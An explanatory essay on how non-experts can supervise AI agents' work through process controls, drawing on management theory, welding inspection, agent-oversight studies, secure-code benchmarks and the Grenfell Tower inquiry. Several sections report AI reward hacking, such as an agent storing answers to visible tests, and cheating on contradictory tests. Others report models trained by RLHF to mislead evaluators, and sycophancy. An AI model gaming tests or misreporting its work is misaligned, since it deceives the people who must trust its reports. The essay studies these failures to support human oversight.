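# How non-experts can oversee AI-assisted work through process controls

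## The problem of supervising work you cannot judge

People now use AI systems to produce software, analyses and research in fields they do not know, and they remain answerable for the result. One way to supervise such work is through process controls, which are rules about how a worker does, checks, records or releases a piece of work. Someone can enforce these rules without judging the work's technical content. One example is "No software goes into use until a second party has tested it." Welding shops, building sites, aircraft hangars and audit firms have relied on such rules for decades, and similar rules might let an untrained person keep an AI system's work in order. How far they can do so depends a good deal on who writes the rules in those trades and who applies them.

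In a fictional example, the manager of a small clinic has no training in software and asks an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a browser or a database) to build a booking system that backs up the patient records every night. After a few days the agent reports that the system is ready. She can check the bookings herself by making an appointment, finding it in the calendar, cancelling it and watching it disappear. The backups are harder to check. She can see a new file for each night, each about the size she would expect, and a log entry marked "backup completed", but she cannot tell whether anyone could rebuild the records from those files. If the agent encrypted them, as a careful engineer would, but left the only copy of the key on the same server, everything would look right until the server failed, and then the files would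 be useless. A fault like this, which does not show in normal use or inspection until particular conditions arise, is a latent defect.

The manager is a non-expert supervisor: she answers for the work and may accept or refuse it, but she could neither do it nor judge it by examining it. What she lacks is domain knowledge, the understanding of a field that lets a person tell good work from bad by looking. She lacks it for backups only. About appointments she knows more than most programmers do, and she would notice at once if the system let two patients book the same slot. (A real healthcare platform, where the line between what the supervisor knew and did not know mattered a great deal, comes up later.)

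### Inspecting, controlling, choosing

She has roughly three options. She can inspect the result. She can control the process, for instance by refusing to open the system to patients until someone has restored a backup. Or she can choose a worker she has reason to believe is competent and leave the rest to them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a related distinction between output-focused and process-focused evaluation in an essay on using AI systems for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, you can read it, which is output-focused, or ask who wrote it and how, which is process-focused. Carlsmith observes that most real evaluation mixes the two, and that the process matters more as your ability to judge the output gets weaker. For the clinic's backups, you have almost no such ability.

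His "process" is broad, though, and includes the AI system itself and how its developers made it, so it covers choosing a worker as well as controlling the work. It is also still a kind of evaluation, because someone has to judge how good the process is. Applying a process control takes less judgment. The manager only has to check whether someone restored a backup, not decide whether restoring one is a good test.

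Carlsmith also names two ways evaluation goes wrong, and both occur in the clinic. They are cluelessness, where you cannot tell what to think of an output, and reward hacking, where an AI system gets a good evaluation by cheating, for example by bypassing the automated tests on its code. If the manager accepts the work once the log contains the line "backup completed", a program that prints the line and copies nothing will pass.

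Process controls are meant to work without domain knowledge. This distinguishes them from "process supervision" in machine learning, in which people or models grade each step of an AI system's reasoning during training, not just the final answer. That method needs domain knowledge at every step. For example, whoever grades a step in a proof has to know whether it follows from the one before.

### Where the clinic falls in Ouchi's table

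In management theory, Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, argued that an organisation can monitor only what workers do and what results from it. Which form of control is available depends on how well the organisation understands the way the work produces its result and how well it can measure that result.

| | Perfect knowledge of how the work is done | Imperfect knowledge of how the work is done |
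|---|---|---|
| **High ability to measure the result** | Monitor behaviour or results (Apollo moon programme) | Monitor results (women's fashion boutique) |
| **Low ability to measure the result** | Monitor behaviour (tin-can plant) | Ritual and ceremony, or "clan" control (research laboratory) |

Managers at the tin-can plant understand the machinery completely, so if every step is done correctly, they know the cans are good without inspecting them. Nobody can write down what makes a good fashion buyer, but the boutique can count sales, margins and markdowns. Apollo's managers could check both the steps and the result, because engineers could specify every step and anyone could see whether the capsule came back. Ouchi argues that it made sense to monitor every step because a single failure would have been disastrous. A corporate research laboratory can't rely on either kind of check, because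 no prescribed steps reliably lead to a discovery, and a discovery's value may take decades to appear.

The clinic's booking calendar belongs in the boutique cell of Ouchi's table, because the manager can see whether the software works even though she has no idea how. For her, the backups belong in the research laboratory cell. A systems administrator would put them in the Apollo cell, since backing up a database is a routine job with well-known methods and a well-known test. Ouchi writes about what an organisation knows as if that knowledge were all in one place, but with a non-expert supervisor the cell depends on who is judging the work. The table is most useful here for showing that somebody else can judge much of what the manager cannot.

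For the laboratory cell, Ouchi's remedy is to carefully select a few people whose long professional schooling has taught them the profession's values as well as its skills, and then trust them. He calls this clan control and notes that it needs stable membership and deep agreement about proper conduct. It is hard to see how the clinic could use it on an AI agent, because the manager has little evidence to select by beyond a product's reputation. Carlsmith makes the same point about research, where you often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying, but such evidence is harder to get for an AI system.

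A non-expert who supervises through rules depends on someone knowing the right process. In Ouchi's account, control through rules works only if those who write them "know which rules to specify in order to achieve the desired performance". An earlier study of employees at five levels of hierarchy, Ouchi and Maguire's *Organizational Control* (1975), reached a similar view, that supervisors control behaviour where they know how means lead to ends and can therefore give proper instruction. A non-expert has to get that knowledge from a published standard, a hired professional or perhaps another AI system.

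Borrowing a rule from an expert can work well. An engineer might give the manager a rule that every month the latest backup must be restored on a clean machine with no connection to the old server, then checked for yesterday's patients. She can enforce this because she can recognise yesterday's patients. The rule moves the backups from the laboratory cell to the boutique cell, where she can measure the result without understanding the work. But it catches the missing key only because it requires a machine with no connection to the old server. Without the engineer's rule, she would probably have asked the agent to show her a restored backup and been satisfied when it restored one on the old server, where the key was.

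Rules also cannot cover every case. Ouchi suggests that an organisation might write a fairly small set of rules covering 90 per cent of events and let a superior settle the remaining 10 per cent (the figures are illustrative, not measured). In his example of a warehouse, the foreman can settle them because he knows the work. In the clinic, the manager has to settle them without that knowledge. If the agent reports that the restore failed because of a version mismatch and proposes to skip this month's test, no rule covers the case and she must decide.

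### Work that hides its faults

Quality managers call a process "special" when nobody can fully verify its result by inspecting it later, so the organisation has to qualify the process itself. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Process* entry reproduces a slightly different definition from the 2015 edition of the vocabulary standard ISO 9000, which applies the term where one cannot "readily or economically" validate that the output conforms. ISO (2026) has since published a fifth edition of that vocabulary. The companion standard ISO 9001, which sets the requirements organisations have to meet, also has a new edition this year. It keeps the core framework, according to ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026*.

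Welding is the usual example. A weld can look sound but be weak inside, and the surest way to find out is to cut it open, which destroys it. *Ensuring safe aerospace products worldwide*, from LRQA, a firm that certifies aerospace suppliers, treats the likely need for destructive testing as the mark of a special process. AIAG's *Best in Class Special Process Assessments for the Auto Industry* also counts heat treatment, plating, soldering, moulding and casting as special processes, and reports that poor parts from such processes have led to warranty claims and to action on vehicles already in use. Manufacturers therefore usually qualify the welding procedure and the welder before the job begins.

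The word "economically" is important in that definition. Answering a user's question about the standard, the consultant Pereira da Cruz (2020), in *ISO 9001 Clause 8.5.1 f*, pointed out that an organisation can test a weld or the sterilisation of an instrument, but that doing so every time normally costs too much. By that measure the clinic's backups are not a special process, because restoring one is cheap and destroys nothing. The corresponding clause for medical devices, *7.5.6 Validation of processes for production and service provision*, is broader. It covers output that an organisation cannot verify or does not verify, so that deficiencies appear only once the product is in use. The backups count as a special process under that wording as long as they go untested, which they do because the manager does not know there is a test to ask for.

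Economists have a related idea, the credence good, which is a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. If a mechanic replaces a part in your car and the car runs well, you will never know whether it would have run just as well with the old part. You would at least discover a bad backup if the server died. The security of the booking system is more like the car repair, since three years without a known break-in could mean that the system is secure or that nobody tried to break in.

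Competition also protects buyers less well when they are buying credence goods. Ouchi describes a parts division in which 22 purchasing staff bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers, while the warehouse needed about 1,400 employees to store and ship them. The division needed so few purchasers because they took competing bids and never had to study how a supplier made its parts. They could also sample what arrived. If the clinic manager collects three quotes for a secure booking system, she learns which is cheapest, but she cannot tell from a sample which is secure.

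In these trades, a non-expert client usually relies on an expert inspector. A family buying a house cannot judge the foundations, but the building inspector can. The car industry's assessments for heat treatment and plating came from car makers and their direct suppliers, who knew what a bad batch looks like. The clinic manager, by contrast, is both client and inspector unless she brings in somebody else. A rule that works well in a trade may owe part of its success to the skill of whoever applies it, and she does not gain that skill by copying the rule.

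### How much understanding supervision assumes

Writers on AI governance have found the same problem in the law, because statutes such as the EU's AI Act require "human oversight" without making clear what the overseer must be able to do. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reviews the literature and distinguishes control from oversight, which regulations tend to merge. Control is operational and acts before or during the system's use to prevent failures. Oversight looks back at what has happened, or sits at the level of policy and management, and works through detection, repair and incentives. The paper uses "supervision" for both together.

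Process controls can be either control or oversight. The manager exercises control when she denies the agent the power to delete patient records, and oversight when she reads the logs every month for failed backups. A restore test before opening day most resembles their example of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its weaknesses. They class red-teaming as oversight, but add that this preventive kind of oversight depends on control. The restore test protects no one unless the manager can also keep the system from going live.

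Control requires either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge on the spot what to allow. The clinic manager cannot judge on the spot, so she depends on the limits, which someone with knowledge has to set. Manheim and Homewood hold that oversight requires sufficient understanding of the system, which generally means its inputs and outputs, its parts and how they interact, and how it responds to change. They warn in particular about systems that include a person merely to tick a box. The clinic manager does not have the understanding they describe. Their argument is based on definitions and earlier literature, not experiments, so "sufficient" has no measured threshold. Still, it directly challenges the idea that process controls can do without domain knowledge, and showing that the rules are easy to follow does not answer it.

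*Supervising unreliable experts*, a blog post by yondonfu, argues that companies have long supervised fallible specialists who know more than their managers, through reporting lines, peer review, red-teaming and retrospectives. The post is opinion without data, but the observation is fair. However, peer review still relies on domain knowledge, because a second expert reads the first one's work and tells the manager what they thought of it. The post also says that supervisors pick up some of this knowledge along the way, and that those who stay too far from the work end up making bad decisions.

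Researchers who study how people supervise machines have mostly assumed that supervisors have this knowledge too. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied systems such as autopilots and industrial robots, divided supervisory control into five stages. The supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine by turning the plan into instructions, monitors it as it runs, intervenes when it goes wrong, and learns from the outcome for the next plan. An intervention can lead back to teaching, so the stages form loops. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers work with AI coding agents and had them draw their own workflows. They recast Sheridan's scheme as seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets. Updating assets means turning repeated guidance into instructions the agent can reuse.

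Park and colleagues admitted only people with at least three years of experience in software or a related research field, because they wanted participants who could judge an agent's output critically. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means the framework describes supervisors with domain knowledge. The clinic manager can wait as well as an expert can, and she can do part of the planning because she knows what a clinic needs. She cannot fix the code by hand, but at the review stage she can open the folder of backups and look at the files.

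## What non-experts miss when they review the finished work

When the clinic manager reviews the booking system, she can try the software or read the agent's account of how it built it. Process controls are meant to make up for what this kind of review misses. In experiments, people tend to catch the faults they would run into by using the result, and they miss many of the others. (Trained inspectors miss faults too, and their miss rates come up later.)

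### Reading the agent's account

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check an agent that browses the web for them. The agent, Magentic-UI, records its plan, its actions and the pages it visited in a trace. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before. The tasks were everyday ones, such as ordering a pizza. Participants understood what they had asked for and could have done it by hand, so they were not non-expert supervisors.

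In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Among attempts that did not hit technical errors or run out of time, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten lists of a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items while the cart held two, and the participant believed the log.

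That participant showed automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it, sometimes even when contrary evidence is visible.

In the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand and asked participants whether the agent's finished answers were correct. One kind was a flowchart of the agent's steps, another was a short text with links to evidence, and the third, the specification, listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions.

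| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | 65% | 100% |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise an agent by judging its process instead of enforcing set rules, since even people who understood the task were often wrong.

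The third study tested a new display built around the specification, with a green tick beside each requirement the agent had met and links to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using each display for four. Accuracy rose from 73 per cent with the old display to 77 per cent with the new one, which means little with so few people. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer took about 230 seconds on average, down from 271. Average confidence rose from 4.2 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale.

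The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with both the old and the new display. The whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected under the old display. Confidence also became less informative. With the old display, average confidence was 3.64 among people who accepted a wrong answer and 5.05 among those who accepted a right one, so low confidence gave some warning of an error. With the new display, the averages were 4.82 for wrong answers and 4.71 for right ones. The ticks may have contributed, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest, because the researchers based them on the agent's own trace, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported that it had met it.

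Participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers. This is a fair measure of over-reliance, although a strict test of automation bias would compare them with people who did the tasks without an agent. Approval fatigue, which sets in when people approve one request after another, is unlikely to explain these mistakes because nobody judged more than eight answers. Participants often checked the arithmetic, or whether the screenshots matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

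### Code that works and code that is secure

A careful participant could have looked up the aquarium's youth price, but security flaws are harder to find because they are latent defects. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents leave such flaws in code that works. The researchers took 150 known vulnerabilities, mostly from public software projects, and removed the code around each one, from a single function up to a large part of the program. Agents then rewrote the missing code from a description of what the software should do, with no mention of security. One set of hidden tests checked whether the result worked, and another attacked it.

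The six agents produced working code on 73.6 to 91.3 per cent of the 450 tasks, but the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced working code on about 89 per cent of tasks and code that was also secure on about 25 per cent, so roughly seven in ten of its working solutions failed the security tests.

In one task, the agent Kimi-K3 rebuilt a feature for importing uploaded files. It wrote 33 checks, fixed a bug they exposed, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests, because the component it used to read the files would create any program object that an uploaded file named, which can let an attacker run code on the server. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe version of the same component. If the clinic manager had tried both versions with an ordinary file,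 she would have seen no difference.

She also could not have judged a solution's security by the number of steps the agent took, because most of the agents took about as many steps to write secure solutions as working but vulnerable ones.

The agents did best on memory safety, where protection is part of careful programming, but even there only 34 per cent of attempts were both working and secure. When protection depended on an unstated policy about which information to withhold, the figure was 0.7 per cent. This is a problem for the clinic, but the manager can help because she knows who may see a patient's record, even if she cannot read the code that enforces those limits.

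Anyone can ask for secure code, and asking helps. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence requesting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from about 25 to 46 per cent. Two other models gained 16 or 17 percentage points, and a fourth gained one point. Most tasks still ended without a working and secure solution, and the added sentence did little to prevent flaws that exposed information.

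Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model was among those tested and also helped write the tests, though it ranked in the middle. A bigger limitation is that every task came from a place where programmers had already made a security mistake, and the team favoured hard cases, so 25 per cent is not an estimate for ordinary software. But earlier benchmarks showed a similar gap between working and secure code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports exploitable vulnerabilities in over 70 per cent of the agent-written code that worked. In *SecureVibeBench* (2025), four agents each produced correct solutions for roughly 40 per cent of tasks, but solutions that were also secure for only about 9 to 14 per cent of tasks.

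### Owning code without understanding it

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found that people learn less about their own code when they work through an agent than when they write it. This weakens the hope that supervisors will pick up domain knowledge as they go, as yondonfu suggested managers would. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited the code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards everyone answered questions about the code they had just submitted, seeing only the snippets included in the questions.

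| Type of question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which functions and elements are in your code? | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| What would the site do if this code changed? | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on the second question, so the agent group barely recognised their own code. The gap disappeared only for questions about how the site would behave. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves but not how the code produces that behaviour. The second explanation would fit the security results.

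The agent group built more accurate websites in less time. In that group, students with weak programming backgrounds did about as well as those with strong backgrounds, so a good website didn't show that the student understood it. When everyone had to extend their code without the agent, the two groups did about equally well, apparently because the agent group's better starting code made up for their weaker understanding.

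Agent users who reviewed edits more carefully tended to understand the work better. Those who accepted edits file by file averaged 0.78 on the questions, compared with 0.62 for those who accepted them automatically. But the careful reviewers also tended to know more to begin with, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average. The participants were students working on one small project with an older model, GPT-4.1, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to other work.

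An account published by Boston University describes the same divide within one person's work. A biostatistician with a medical degree used AI tools to build a pipeline that finds research papers and extracts their statistics. The biostatistician caught wrong statistics and missing results that the model's own quality control had missed, then read the code and found that the model had replaced established methods with its own approach. But neither the biostatistician nor the colleagues who helped could review the software engineering, so they spot-checked the output instead.

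### Fluent answers

Patients cannot test medical advice the way they can test software, so they have to judge it largely by how it reads. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, now a very old model, answer 150 questions from an online health platform. Four physicians evaluated the answers, and 44 per cent were rated low in accuracy. In one experiment, 96 members of the public rated a selection of AI and doctors' answers without knowing which were which. They called 87 per cent of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 81 per cent of the doctors' answers and 95 per cent of the high-accuracy AI answers. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy AI advice as the doctors' advice.

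The three kinds of answer were about equally long, so length does not explain this. But participants found the AI answers, accurate or not, easier to understand than the doctors'. They seem to have taken clear writing as a sign of correct content, although the experiment did not vary clarity on its own. Some of the physicians' "low accuracy" labels may also be too harsh, because in a further test, physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them lower than physicians who did not know.

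People are sometimes right to prefer the fuller answer. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists compared an AI answer of about 290 words with a human one of about 55, and rated the AI answer higher for both accuracy and completeness. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, reports that clinicians generally found no major harmful errors in AI answers, though a few were potentially harmful. If most fluent answers are right, trusting them usually does little harm, but a reader who trusts them for their fluency cannot pick out the wrong ones.

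### Training for approval

Training may also produce fluent errors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, build a second model that predicts those ratings, and train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. If the raters approve convincing mistakes, this process rewards the model for making them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models. One model answered questions about long texts, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. Another wrote programs, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. After the programming model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the students approved 14 percentage points more of its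 programs, although hardly any more were correct. The share of wrong programs they approved rose from 30 to 48 per cent. The share of wrong answers about the texts that evaluators approved rose from 41 to 65 per cent under one version of the training and from 47 to 70 per cent under another.

The evaluators checked the programs written after training at least as carefully as those written before, spending slightly longer on them and running slightly more tests. But a pilot had shown that people usually try only two or three simple inputs, so the researchers imitated human approval by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests available. After this training, the model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model misled people far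 less often.

The models were tiny by today's standards and the programming reward was simulated, so those rates do not describe current systems. Later work studies a related problem, sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model validated a user's claim to be a god and a prophet. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally analyses how people's stated preferences can make a model more sycophantic.

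Sycophancy makes it less useful for a non-expert to ask the agent whether it is sure, which is one of the few checks that seem to need no expertise. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model changes its answer under challenge, an observer can't tell whether it has corrected a mistake or just given in. If the clinic manager questions the backups and the agent apologises and rewrites them, she has learned very little about either version.

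### Where reviewers did well

Some kinds of help do improve review. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes research in which people who read AI-written critiques of code caught more bugs than people working unaided. It adds that reviewers may be unable to tell whether a critique is accurate, which is one reason researchers have proposed debates between AI systems.

Comparing answers may also help non-experts. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* had evaluators at three levels, labelled beginner, advanced and expert, compare chatbot and physician answers to 70 questions about medicines. The beginner preferred the physician's answer in 69 cases and the expert in all 70. The beginner also reported wrong information in 46 per cent of the chatbot's answers, close to the expert's 56 per cent. However, agreement on which answers contained the errors was poor, so the beginner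 could probably tell which answer was better but not reliably identify the errors. The "beginner" may also have had some medical training, which the clinic manager's patients would not have.

People did best when they knew what a correct result looked like and could see the result. Eight of the nine pizza orders were right, and anyone could confirm this by comparing the cart with the order. The aquarium savings looked equally plausible whether the agent had found the youth price or made it up, so a participant had to know that the price needed checking. The specification stated what the answer had to satisfy, and in the second study people who used it caught the most wrong answers.

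## Written requirements and acceptance criteria

In the study of web-browsing agents, people caught the most wrong answers when they had a list of requirements for a correct answer. Many trades give their inspectors such a list. Experts agree in advance on what is good enough to pass and publish it as acceptance criteria. Comparing work with these criteria takes much less knowledge than forming an opinion from scratch.

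### How deep a groove may be

The American Welding Society's D1.1 code for steel structures sets limits on the flaws an inspector can find by eye. One is undercut, an unfilled groove that the welding arc melts into the steel along the edge of the weld. Stress concentrates in the groove, so a crack can start there.

To check a weld for undercut, a groove along its edge, the inspector cleans the weld, looks along both edges under good light, and measures the deepest part of the groove with a gauge. They then look up the limit. For steel under an inch thick, the general limit is 1 mm if the structure carries a steady load, according to Open Exam Prep's *Clause 8 — Inspection and Acceptance Criteria*, a study guide for inspectors. If the load comes and goes, as on a crane girder, the limit falls to 0.25 mm where the weld runs across the direction of pull in a main member. A groove 0.8 mm deep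 would pass in an office frame but could fail in the girder. Clause5's *AWS D1.1:2025 · Clause 8 · Table 8.1* explains that inspectors call any such flaw a discontinuity, and call it a "defect" only when it exceeds its limit.

A National Academies report on bridge welds describes some of the research behind limits like these. Engineers ran fatigue tests on welds that contained pores and trapped slag to find the stress level at the flaw below which no crack would grow. One US study recommended a threshold of 2.5 in the field's units, while the limits in a British standard imply 1.5 to 2.0. Although the experts differ, a bridge inspector needs only the figure in the code.

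The measuring still takes some skill. In a guide to visual examination, since replaced, AWS (2000) listed eyesight, equipment, experience and training among the prerequisites. An untrained person might measure the wrong groove. The correct limit also depends on whether the weld's load will be steady, which they can only learn from the engineer's drawings. If they use the wrong limit, they will reach the wrong conclusion even if they measure correctly. Caltrans, California's transport department, prints definitions and drawings beside the limits in its table, which helps people recognise the flaws. But the table also forbids weld metal that has not penetrated the steel, which is hard to see from the surface. The welding engineer Miller argues in *Creating Quality with Visual Inspection* that good welds depend on controlling the process, and that people too often think of visual inspection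 only once the weld is complete.

### Tests written before the agent starts

In software, the acceptance criteria are written requirements and the tests based on them. The clinic manager might write "two patients can never hold the same slot", and a programmer could write an automated test that tries to book one slot twice. It helps to write the requirements and tests before the agent starts, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that you wanted whatever the software does.

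It also helps if someone other than the agent writes the tests. An agent that misreads a requirement will probably build the misreading into both the code and the test, so the test will pass. Kimi-K3's own checks missed the security hole in its file import.

If the manager cannot hire a programmer, she might ask a second agent to turn her requirements into checks. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested how well four agents write checks from a plain-language specification. A good check rejects a program that breaks the specification and accepts one that meets it. The agents managed both on 45 to 63 per cent of the 291 tasks. They missed the violation on 18 to 35 per cent and rejected a correct program on 15 to 27 per cent. A programmer could investigate a false alarm and see that the check was wrong, but the manager would probably send the working program back for repair.

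For security, she can start from the Application Security Verification Standard, a free list of requirements for web software published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. She can check some of the requirements herself. For example, the standard requires passwords to have at least eight characters, so she can try to register with seven. Another requirement covers programs that rebuild objects from untrusted data, which is where Kimi-K3's file import went wrong. She would never have thought of that requirement and cannot test it herself, but because it is on the list, she knows to ask someone who can.

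### Requirements nobody wrote down

The manager asked for nightly backups but did not know to ask about the key, so any test based on her requirements would have passed. She would not have learned of the problem from the test report either, since it lists only the tests that somebody wrote.

Only she could supply some of the other missing requirements. The agents in Wu and colleagues' study did worst when nobody had told them which information to withhold. Even an agent with expertise in encryption may still need to be told that the clinic's bookkeeper is allowed to see invoices but not diagnoses. Clinic staff, like experts, leave out what is obvious to them. Before the work starts, she could ask an engineer, or even the agent, for a list of questions about the clinic that must be answered to build the system safely. She can answer those questions, but she can't tell whether the list is complete.

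### Not knowing the right answer

Even with a full list of requirements, someone has to know what a correct result looks like. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on tests that use language models, divides a test into four parts: an input, the program, its output and the oracle, which is whatever decides if the output is correct. Its example is a program that identifies leap years. For 1900, the program correctly answers "no", because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. A tester who knew only that leap years are divisible by 4 would fail this program and pass one that answered "yes". The test-oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a reliable oracle.

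Even specialists can be unable to say what the correct result is. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) describes software that applies medical rules, each of which can return a pass, a fail, a warning or "not applied". The paper reports that it was unclear which of these was right for a randomly generated input. It suggests comparing a new version with an old one, comparing the software with another program for the same rules, asking a language model, or changing the input in a way whose effect is known.

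Non-experts can often use that last method. The clinic manager may not know what the year's tax total should be, but she knows that the twelve monthly totals should add up to it. This check only catches inconsistency, though, so a program that applies the wrong tax rate every month will pass.

When people lack a good oracle, they tend to measure a stand-in, as the manager would if she accepted the line "backup completed". Programmers do this too. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real faults in public software, counts a repair as correct if it passes a set of tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass once the fault is gone. The Decoder reports that the research organisation METR asked maintainers, who decide what goes into such projects, to review 296 AI-written repairs, and that they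 would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, often because the repair did not fix the underlying problem.

The maintainers in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) accepted only 68 per cent of the original human-written repairs, and METR adjusted its results for this strictness. METR also thinks that better prompting might get more of the agents' work through review, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what agents can do.

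Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems it audited had tests that rejected correct solutions. One reason, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, is that programmers often write a test to check one specific change rather than to set a general standard.

### Passing the test and missing the purpose

An agent that can see the tests may aim at them instead of at what its user wanted. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this on 30 programming tasks, the largest of which was to build the core of an operating system. Each agent received a specification and a set of visible tests that checked features one at a time. The researchers kept back other tests, which combined the same features the way a real user would. The specification covered everything in both sets, so a program that really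 met it should pass both. They measured the difference:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. It could combine two tables and group rows, but it failed when a query needed both. The largest gaps between visible and hidden test results tended to occur in the largest programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

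Deliberate exploits were rare. In the most striking one, an agent asked to build a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, stored the answers to the visible tests and looked them up. This version passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The automated search kept the fake because it scored better on the visible tests. The clinic manager would have chosen it too if she had seen only those scores.

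Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. Much of it came from agents that built features separately and never got them to work together, and some combinations may have been hard. When the researchers made tests of combined features visible, the database gap fell from 35 to 9 points, but the compiler gap grew by 25 points. The test report made the software look better than it was, whatever the cause of the gap.

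*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measured cheating by using tests that contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass only by exploiting the tests. Leading models often did, and stronger models generally cheated more. In *SpecBench*, however, stronger models had smaller gaps. This may be because stronger models are more likely to do the work properly when they can, and better at getting around the tests when they can't. If so, contradictory requirements are risky, and a non-expert may well write some without noticing. The manager can at least tell the agent to stop and report any conflict between the requirements and the tests.

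She can also ask whoever writes the tests to keep some of them from the agent. If one of these fails and she sends it to the agent for repair, it is no longer hidden, so she will need new ones. And she can have her receptionists run an imaginary day at the clinic on the new system, booking, moving, cancelling and billing the same patients. This uses the features together, as the hidden tests did, and needs no programming knowledge. (Seeded faults, which someone puts into the work on purpose to see whether the checkers find them, come later.)

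### Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in cladding panels with a combustible plastic core, and most of the insulation behind them was also combustible. The client, the Tenant Management Organisation that ran the borough's council housing, relied on designers, contractors, product certificates, official guidance and the council's building control officers to make the walls safe. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in 2024, describes how these safeguards failed.

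The test evidence was misleading. Under the British standard BS 8414, a laboratory sets fire to a complete wall, and the result applies only to that combination of materials. Kingspan's K15 insulation passed as part of one wall in 2005, and the inquiry found that Kingspan then sold it for tall buildings in general, knowing that the test did not support this. Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, added fire-resistant boards to its test wall and did not mention them in its marketing. A client with no knowledge of fire engineering could have compared the materials in Celotex's published test with those in its own design and seen that the cladding was different, but this would not have revealed the extra boards.

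Certificates were supposed to spare clients from reading test reports, but by the time Grenfell Tower was refurbished, they had become what the Grenfell Tower Inquiry calls "a powerful marketing tool". The British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products, had certified the tower's cladding panels, Reynobond 55 PE. Their manufacturer, Arconic, had tests showing that the panels burned much worse when folded into "cassettes", as they were at Grenfell, than when riveted flat. Arconic did not give the board those results, so the certificate did not warn of the difference. Local Authority Building Control, which represents council building control teams, certified the Celotex and Kingspan insulation without taking basic steps to make sure the certificates were accurate.

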